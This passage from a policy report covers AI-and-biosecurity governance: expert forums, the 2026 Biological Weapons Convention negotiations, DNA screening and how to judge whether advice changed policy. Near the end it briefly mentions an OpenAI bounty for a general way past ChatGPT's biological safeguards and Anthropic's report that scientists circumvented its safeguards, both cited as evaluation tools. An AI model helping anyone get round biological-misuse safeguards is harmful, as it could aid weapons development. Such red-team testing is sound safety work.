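| Standard evaluations | Companies' results still hard to compare in October 2026 |
| An overall account of the risks | A statement by more than 35 experts in 2025 |

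NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* also lists a managed access framework, which covers levels of risk, tiers of access and ways to verify that users are legitimate. NTI has therefore produced most of what it could write on its own, but progress has been slower where screening companies or AI developers had to change their products or practices. The metadata standard will face the same difficulty, because it only helps if toolmakers record the information and DNA suppliers read it.

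The Forum has a wider geographical range than most groups in this field. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists 19 members, including people from Tianjin University, the Indian Institute of Science, Redeemer's University in Nigeria, Applied Science University in Jordan, Google DeepMind and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. Only one of the 19 is listed with a government agency, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research but doesn't regulate it. NTI describes policymakers as part of the Forum, and members can choose not to be named, so other officials may belong. Even so, a body that wants governments to adopt its proposals should be able to name the officials who will take them back to their governments.

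### Twenty-five experts in Paris

On 11 February 2025, RAND and NTI held a workshop alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its subject was AI safety institutes, the kind of government testing body that Britain and the United States had set up. The roughly 25 experts who attended came from government, industry and research in advanced industrial economies, a narrower group than the Forum's.

They filled in questionnaires beforehand. This is a cheap way to learn where people disagree before the most senior person in the room has spoken. There were three sessions, on risk thresholds and the responses to them, on research priorities, and on sharing resources and good practice. RAND lists eight actions that participants proposed:

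1. Form flexible "coalitions of the willing" to develop solutions.
2. Find focal points for cooperation between sectors, through organisations such as the World Health Organization and UN institutes.
3. Improve coordination among government agencies and regulators.
4. Develop international standards, including unified safety frameworks.
5. Use scenario planning to prepare for emergencies.
6. Explain risks in ways that suit each audience.
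7. Invest in measuring risk and in safe environments for testing.
8. Balance progress with risk reduction, under the heading of "responsible innovation".

The seventh is the most useful, because a funder could act on it by paying for harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments. The second at least names organisations. The last is a principle that probably nobody at the workshop opposed, and it doesn't specify any action for an agency to take.

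RAND published its account on 24 September 2025, more than seven months after the event. The workshop has still had more follow-up than most single meetings, because its organisers stayed in the field. Attal-Juncqua and Zakaria, two of the seven people who wrote it up, later worked on the January 2026 safeguards workshop and the Global Risk Index. RAND's December 2026 framework ties thresholds to responses, as participants in Paris had wanted. Nobody can show that the workshop caused any of this, but RAND had permanent staff who could take up its ideas.

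### Why the weapons treaty has no inspectors

A coalition of the willing appeals to people who have watched treaty negotiations. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. According to NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025), it was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban the production of an entire class of weapons. But it has no staff who can inspect laboratories, test AI models or rule that a state has violated the treaty. Its small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, mainly organises meetings and collects states' reports.

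One reason is how the treaty defines a weapon. It bans biological agents and toxins unless somebody holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit it. This definition covers even a virus that AI might design next year, but it makes violations hard to prove, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) identifies the treaty's critical weakness as the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of verification. It proposes that investigators look at indicators such as technical risk, oversight by senior officials, negligence and transparency.

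The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by their purpose, yet it has had inspectors since 1997, so intent can't be the whole explanation for why the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Biology is harder to inspect, partly because a small sample can quickly be grown into a large stock, so counting stored samples proves little. Politics has mattered at least as much. States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a binding protocol with declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

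*How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) describes three days of talks in December 2023 that got past this old dispute. Participants recognised that investigators may now be able to use publicly available data and microbial forensics, which traces where a microbe came from, in ways that weren't possible around 2000. Revill still sees a gap between what is technically possible and what member states will accept.

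States disagree about what to verify. In February 2026 the United States proposed concentrating on the treaty's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Other states wanted to include Article X, which promises cooperation in the peaceful use of biology. Some insist that every verification measure be legally binding, while others would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding measures. The negotiators work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

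Funding is also short. CBW Events (2025) reports an estimate that a group meeting 20 days a year to discuss verification would cost about $600,000, or roughly 30% of the treaty's annual budget. The whole budget is therefore about $2 million a year, close to the cost of the Active Site trial. Inspections would cost far more.

### What civil society brought to Geneva

Non-governmental organisations can't vote in the treaty's meetings, but they can submit papers and sometimes speak. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) scheduled an informal session for their statements on 16 December 2025, the second day of the annual meeting.

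INHR, a non-profit with a base in Geneva, prepared 20 recommendations on AI and biology for that meeting. They grew out of a dialogue on military AI among American, Chinese and other experts, which set up a working group on biology in May 2024. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) lists 14 endorsing organisations, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and groups from India and Guinea. None of them speaks for a government, but the list is evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on a text, which their diplomats had not managed to do that month.

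The recommendations cover both general-purpose models and biological AI tools, and concentrate on harms that could spread around the world. Several are specific enough to use:

- Governments should be able to test models for dangerous abilities themselves, using safe substitutes for any experiment that might create a dangerous organism.
- Tests should cover models, robots and other tools working together, as well as single models.
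- Each government should name one agency as its technical contact for other governments.
- States should consider a way for the Convention to provide scientific advice on AI and other new technologies.

The contact agency is probably the best value of these recommendations. If a laboratory in one country discovers a dangerous ability in a model from another, it needs to know whom to call, and naming an existing office costs almost nothing. Other recommendations require much less of governments. For example, one says they should "consider under what circumstances" to regulate open models, which they could satisfy through discussion alone.

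### The negotiations of 2026

States had decided in 2022 to develop a scientific advice mechanism for the treaty, so INHR's proposal supported an existing plan. A working group has been negotiating the details, along with verification, reporting and aid. The group had not adopted its final report by December 2025 and had to add a session in February (Guthrie, 2025).

By the end of February, delegates had agreed that a committee of up to 25 experts would write the mechanism's reports. A larger group open to experts from all member states would discuss the science, and temporary groups could examine particular topics. The temporary groups would normally need 60 days' notice to meet, or less if their members agreed. Biological AI tools would be an obvious early topic. A group on these tools could warn states about a new capability, but it would have no power to test a company's model or visit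 a laboratory.

The 2026 sessions made more progress than headlines about the treaty might suggest. The share of the draft that delegates had provisionally agreed rose from about 60% to 75% in February, and reached 93.5% by the end of August. These percentages can mislead because every paragraph remains provisional until states accept the whole document, and the unresolved paragraphs contain the hardest political choices. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie describes delegates objecting in the formal session to wording they had accepted informally.

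The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing reports that AI had designed new viruses. On the last day, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". CBW Events reports that some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could cover investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice they need.

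The final session opened on 7 December 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled it to end on 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty has no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance. He urged them to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. An agreed report would go to a review conference in 2027. If that conference fails to adopt the scientific mechanism, the next one isn't due until 2032, when the AI tools of 2026 will be largely out of date.

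### China, the Tianjin guidelines and other views

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are ten principles that scientists and institutions can use to write codes of conduct. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, published them in 2021. They cover subjects such as training, research risk management, the publication of results and the duties of institutions. INHR cites them as a model for AI and biology because they aim to prevent misuse without holding back useful research. They are voluntary, so they have the same weakness as the protein designers' commitments.

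In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence in the draft report that mentioned the guidelines. China replied that an earlier version had said states would "endorse" them, and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran suggested the still weaker "take note". An American university had helped to write the guidelines and the Global Health Security Agenda's working group had supported them, so their content was probably not the main objection. The episode shows that convenors may be unable to keep technical work separate from relations between governments. It may also be a reason to publish joint guidelines under a name that credits no single country.

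Several other states see biosecurity partly as a question of fairness. India wants any verification to apply equally to all states. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporting countries want the decision to remain theirs. In August Niger asked that the scientific mechanism reflect "equitable geographical representation", and only the United States delegation did not join a consensus on the wording. Russia wants states to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad.

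A company in California may regard managed access to biological AI as a safety measure, but a scientist whose country has been refused laboratory equipment may see it as another refusal. Developers could address part of this concern by publishing their criteria for access, accepting credentials from universities in any country and giving rejected users a way to appeal.

Attendance also affects whose views count. At one point in August, five small groups were negotiating at the same time, and some delegations had only one person available. A sponsorship programme funded by the EU and five countries brought 33 experts from developing states. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that non-governmental organisations can help small delegations by explaining technical questions in terms they can act on. This help is valuable, but a delegation that relies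 on one organisation for its briefings may absorb that organisation's priorities.

### Donors, turnover and overlap

Diplomats have argued openly about what donors should get in return for funding, a question that expert bodies seldom discuss in public. Under one proposal in February, a member state that gave more than 10% of a cooperation fund's annual target could have sent an observer to the group overseeing the fund. Other donors would have had to give more than 20%. Some delegates thought this would give donors too much influence, and others feared that donors would give less without it.

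The expert bodies face the same choice with fewer donors. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs gifts from entrepreneurs, paid for the dialogue behind INHR's recommendations. Sentinel Bio, which makes grants for biosecurity, endorsed those recommendations and has a representative in NTI's Forum. Open Philanthropy has supported work at both NTI and RAND. Two or three funders could change their priorities in the same year and leave several bodies short of staff. That is a more immediate danger than donors changing findings, and these ties don't prove that any donor has done so. Each body could publish the share of its income that comes from its largest donor and try to keep a year's costs in reserve. Government money isn't necessarily safer, as the unfunded duties in the DNA screening policy show.

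Permanent institutions lose people too. Two of the 14 people who wrote the Joint Research Centre's study had changed employers or departments by the time it appeared, one of them to a medical technology business. Staggered terms help a group retain experience. If members serve three years and a third leave each year, two-thirds of the group always has at least a year's experience. Under the arrangement gaining support in February, states would instead approve the treaty's whole expert committee as a package at a review conference. Unless they reappoint some members, the committee could lose all its experience at once every five years.

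Closeness to industry is harder to avoid, because companies own the models and most of the evidence about them. Delegates in Geneva asked what would happen if an expert on the new committee failed to declare a conflict of interest. Guthrie, who has served on such committees, answered that experts take declarations seriously because failing to declare a conflict would damage their reputations. That risk is probably a weaker deterrent for someone whose next job is likely to be at an AI company. The committee can have members with no financial interest write its conclusions, as a workshop can.

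These institutions also often repeat each other's recommendations. NTI's working group in October 2024, the Paris workshop in February 2025 and INHR's paper in December 2025 all recommended better or more standard ways to test models. Five of the 14 organisations that endorsed INHR's paper have someone on the Forum's public list of 19 members, so the agreement between the two is less independent than it looks. Some overlap is worth funding, because a Chinese scientist may be able to join an informal dialogue but not a meeting run by the US government, and one body can continue if another closes. Before funding a new forum, a funder could ask its organisers which of the existing forums' recommendations they would carry out.

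## Judging whether an expert process worked

Funders want to know whether past workshops and forums changed anything before they pay for more, but organisers can seldom tell them. *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports a search, mainly in Britain, that found 1,923 activities aimed at bringing researchers and policymakers together. Only about 6% had been evaluated, including none of the 58 that reward researchers for their impact.

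### Three qualities of advice that people use

An evaluator can start with how the advice looked to its intended audience. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, drew on cases from water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. They found that advice needs three qualities before people will act on it:

- Credibility: the audience believes that the information is scientifically sound.
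- Relevance, which they call salience: the information bears on a choice the audience faces, and arrives in time.
- Legitimacy: the audience thinks that the process was fair and considered its interests.

The team's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts are more likely to work when they improve all three together. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* later applied much the same list to international health advice.

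An expert process that is strong in one quality can still fail because it lacks another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had little effect because its intended readers, the governments in the biodiversity treaty, weren't interested in the questions the scientists asked. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, developing countries doubted its fairness because so few of their scientists took part.

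Organisers often have to trade relevance, credibility and fairness against one another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Keeping officials out protects credibility, but the experts may then answer questions that don't help the government. Inviting more groups can make a process fairer but may distract from the decision at hand.

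The Washington roundtable kept speakers anonymous and did not ask for endorsements. This made it easier for congressional staff to attend, which probably made the discussion more relevant, but it also made the published findings somewhat less credible.

Some arrangements improve all three qualities. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for computer models of the aquifer that supplies their water. Federal scientists did the modelling and had colleagues review it. A district manager and an agricultural adviser acted as go-betweens and answered to both groups. Several water districts in Texas were ready to limit pumping but had no such links to scientists, so they lacked the evidence to persuade their farmers.

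The framework's weakness is that anyone can explain a failure afterwards by finding a missing quality, and Cash and colleagues admit they have no formula for the right balance. Evaluators should therefore rate the three qualities before they learn what officials did. They should also question the officials, the experts and the affected researchers separately, because each group may judge the same process differently.

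### Why policymakers do or don't use research

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies of what helps or hinders officials in using evidence, and counts how many mentioned each factor.

| Leading barriers | Studies | Leading aids | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor access to research | 63 | Good access to research | 65 |
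| Unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings | 54 | Collaboration | 49 |
| Bad timing or lack of opportunity | 42 | Clear, relevant and reliable findings | 46 |
| Policymakers' lack of research skills | 26 | Relationships with policymakers | 39 |
| Costs | 25 | Relationships with researchers or information staff | 37 |

The counts can't show how much each factor matters. The data included people's perceptions in 109 of the studies, but observations of evidence being used in only 11. Researchers also wrote nearly all of the studies, and they may prefer to blame poor access rather than a weak argument when a ministry ignores their work.

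*What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) covers 164 studies. Only 18 had a comparison group, and only seven of those measured whether policymakers used evidence. None tested contact between researchers and policymakers on its own, although people often say it helps, and none followed the effects through to social or economic results.

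Individual trials have had mixed results. Policy briefs on agriculture and nutrition brought readers without prior views closer to the evidence, but had little effect on readers with strong ones. In Canadian public health departments, researchers combined tailored messages with a knowledge broker, who helps staff find and apply research. Use of evidence rose in departments that had placed little value on research and fell in those that already valued it highly. One of the more promising results came from an American programme that taught researchers how policy is made and linked them with policymakers who needed quick answers.

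Most of this research is about health, including almost 70% of the studies that Nduku and colleagues used to examine what helps or hinders such programmes. Oliver and colleagues found similar barriers in other fields, but suspected that this was partly because researchers had used similar methods. *Scientific evidence and public policy* (Suazo-Galdames, Saracostti and Chaple-Gil, 2025) adds political resistance and fragmented advice to the barriers, and standing advisory bodies to the things that help. This review deserves less weight because more than half of its studies were also about health, and its selection figures leave 95 studies, not the 119 it reports.

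The findings on timing and clarity probably carry over to biological AI. The 2025 order on DNA screening left experts 90 days to influence the revision, and the biosafety officers in Reno couldn't tell what a policy required of them. The usual advice to make research more accessible carries over less well, because some of the most relevant evidence could be dangerous to share. Officials trying to prevent biological attacks also have very few cases to learn from, whereas health officials can often see within a few years whether fewer people are falling ill.

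### A ladder of influence

Evidence that an expert process had influence can be ranked in four levels. The weakest is a citation of the report, which shows only that the writer knew of it. Citations can also spread misleading figures, as happened with the claim that 76% of interviewees were worried about misuse.

On the second rung, the experts' wording or idea appears in an official text. The FCDO Research Commissioning Centre, which the British foreign ministry set up, mentions that researchers can detect this by coding the research language in US legislative texts. Its *What does evidence-informed policymaking look like?* also lists other indicators. A distinctive definition or number is better evidence than a general idea, since many people could have proposed "stronger screening" independently.

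A rule reaches the third stage, practice, when someone funds and enforces it. Practice can lag far behind policy. Zakaria and colleagues report that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it.

The highest level of success is a fall in the risk itself, which even a funded programme may not achieve. The US government built BioWatch to detect biological agents released in cities. The Federation of American Scientists notes that natural microbes often set it off and that the false alarms undermined trust in it.

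A fall in the risk of a rare event is almost impossible to observe. Suppose a country faces a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic biological attack, and a new policy halves it. These figures are invented. The chance of ten years without an attack is

without the policy: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%

with the policy: 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95.1%

Ten quiet years are therefore almost as likely without the policy as with it. A quiet record would have to last about 457 years to be ten times as likely with the policy as without it.

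Evaluators have to rely on substitutes, such as compliance audits and red-team tests. An audit checks whether people do what the rule requires, for example whether a supplier verifies its customers and keeps records. A red-team test checks whether a safeguard still works when somebody tries to beat it. Examples include mock DNA orders and an OpenAI competition that, according to the Congressional Research Service, offers up to $50,000 for a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Evaluators need both audits and tests. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening mandates risk becoming "compliance exercises without substantive security value" unless somebody can measure what the tools detect.

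A supplier that catches all 30 mock orders in a red-team test could still be missing nearly 10% of such orders, because a supplier with that miss rate would catch all 30 about one time in twenty. An average across suppliers can also hide the weakest one, which an attacker would look for.

Counting the people who get around a safeguard shows how often it fails, but not how many of those people are attackers. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had circumvented its safeguards, the company described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm.

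### What became of the five options

FAS published the five policy options from its Washington roundtable in January 2026. Eleven months later, four had made some progress, mostly for reasons that predated the meeting, and one had produced no visible results.

| Option | By December 2026 | How far it had got | Under way before the roundtable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models quickly for uplift | Voluntary government testing; a Senate bill on evaluation tools | Some testing, but no legal duty on developers | Yes, the government tested a Claude model in 2024 |
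| Fund long-term research on uplift | No federal law funding it in the Congressional Research Service's November overview | No visible progress | Privately run trials had begun |
| Strengthen DNA screening | A White House policy in November 2026 | Official text, not yet fully in force | Yes, the president had ordered a revision |
| Managed access and monitoring | OpenAI and Anthropic limit access to some biological abilities | In use at some companies | Unclear |
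| Coordinate federal work | One review board for high-risk biological research | Official text, mainly about laboratory work | Yes, under the same presidential order |

The roundtable deserves very little credit for what looks like its biggest success, DNA screening. President Trump ordered the revision on 5 May 2025, more than five weeks before the experts met. Mehta and Hopkins list 25 American policy actions on screening up to February 2026, from reports and letters to bills and executive orders, and 23 of them came before the roundtable. Officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had already made recommendations on screening, attended the roundtable, so some of the influence may have run from officials to the experts.

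The May 2025 order also led to the July 2026 policy on dangerous research, which accounts for most of the progress on coordination. The policy brings several sets of rules together but places few requirements on AI developers, so it only partly does what FAS wanted.

Managed access is harder to judge. OpenAI released its biology model to approved users in April 2026 and published a framework for managing biological and other severe risks in May. In June, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers be required to test their models, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. All of this came after the FAS publication, but the companies were already working on safeguards, so the timing doesn't show that FAS caused it. FAS didn't name the companies at the roundtable, so an outsider wouldn't know which ones to ask.

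The Congressional Research Service's November overview covers many of the same topics and doesn't mention the roundtable. The omission is weak evidence, because the overview is short and leaves out many other meetings. Eleven months is also a short time in which to judge, since an expert board's advice to tie research funding to DNA screening took 17 years to become policy. Congressional aides may also have used what they learned in ways that no public document records.

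Credit should depend on how much a process changed the chance of an outcome. Suppose the roundtable raised the chance of a new screening policy from 90% to 91%, and the chance that Congress will fund research on uplift within five years from 10% to 15%. On these invented figures, the roundtable would deserve five times as much credit for the research as for the policy, even though only the policy has happened so far. A convenor may therefore make more difference by working on a neglected option than on one that is already under way.

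To estimate such changes, an evaluator can interview the people who drafted the official text, ask which documents they consulted, and compare dated drafts. It helps to ask first what influenced them, without naming the roundtable, because people tend to be polite about meetings they attended.

### Criticisms of expert circles

Critics say that the same few people keep advising governments. Edward You, a former FBI agent who worked on the 2010 screening guidance, offers some support for this in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). The group behind the guidance had to work out what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it, but it did much less on intent, where its expertise was weaker. He would now invite people who understand logistics and the relationships between vendors and customers. Critics of Asilomar complained more broadly that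 the public had no say.

Organisers can argue that few people understand both AI and biology, and that newcomers would spend the day catching up. That is a good reason to invite some of the usual experts, but a purchasing manager can explain how a laboratory orders DNA without understanding protein design.

A second complaint is that a few donors, such as the Future of Life Institute, pay for much of the work. One reply is that they paid for it when governments didn't, but a donor who worries about catastrophe is more likely to pay for a meeting about it than for one on whether people exaggerate the risk. One test is whether the same donor has also funded work by sceptics.

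Readers also care who is behind a document. In one trial that Nduku and colleagues reviewed, global health professionals in French-speaking Africa were more likely to report using a policy brief when its stated author was an African funder or an international organisation than when it was a European or North American organisation. Shared funding can therefore reduce a report's influence even if the donor had no part in writing it.

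Companies have an interest in the rules they help to write. To keep screening rules from favouring large DNA suppliers, Mehta and Hopkins propose public technical standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that a small supplier doesn't have to build its own system. Companies' advice should also be open to inspection. Mehta and Hopkins cite "confidential conversations" with the leaders of two industry groups to support the point that the details of a screening law matter, so readers can't find out which details the leaders wanted.

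You's other complaint is that discussions of AI and biosecurity neglect the benefits, and he wants at least as much attention given to how AI can expand the solutions. None of the five FAS options comes with an estimate of how much it would delay or discourage useful research. A meeting about risk can reasonably concentrate on risk, since AI's benefits to biology have many other advocates, including the commission that asked Congress for $15 billion. Even so, each recommendation should include an estimate of whom it would burden and by how much, so that officials can see both sides of the trade-off.

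Outsiders could check many of these criticisms if organisers published:

- the participants' names, or at least their sectors, and which groups declined to come
- who paid, how much, and whether they chose any of the questions, authors or guests
- participants' financial interests, including patents and shares
- the draft recommendations, the votes on them and the reasons for dissent
- what the organisers sent to officials, and when
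- what they expected to change, and by what date

Organisers should write down the last item before the meeting, so they can't redefine success afterwards. In June 2025, for instance, FAS could have predicted that Congress would fund research on uplift by the end of 2026. It could also have predicted that the White House would replace the DNA screening framework. But the order had already been signed, so a correct prediction would have been almost no evidence of whether the roundtable worked.
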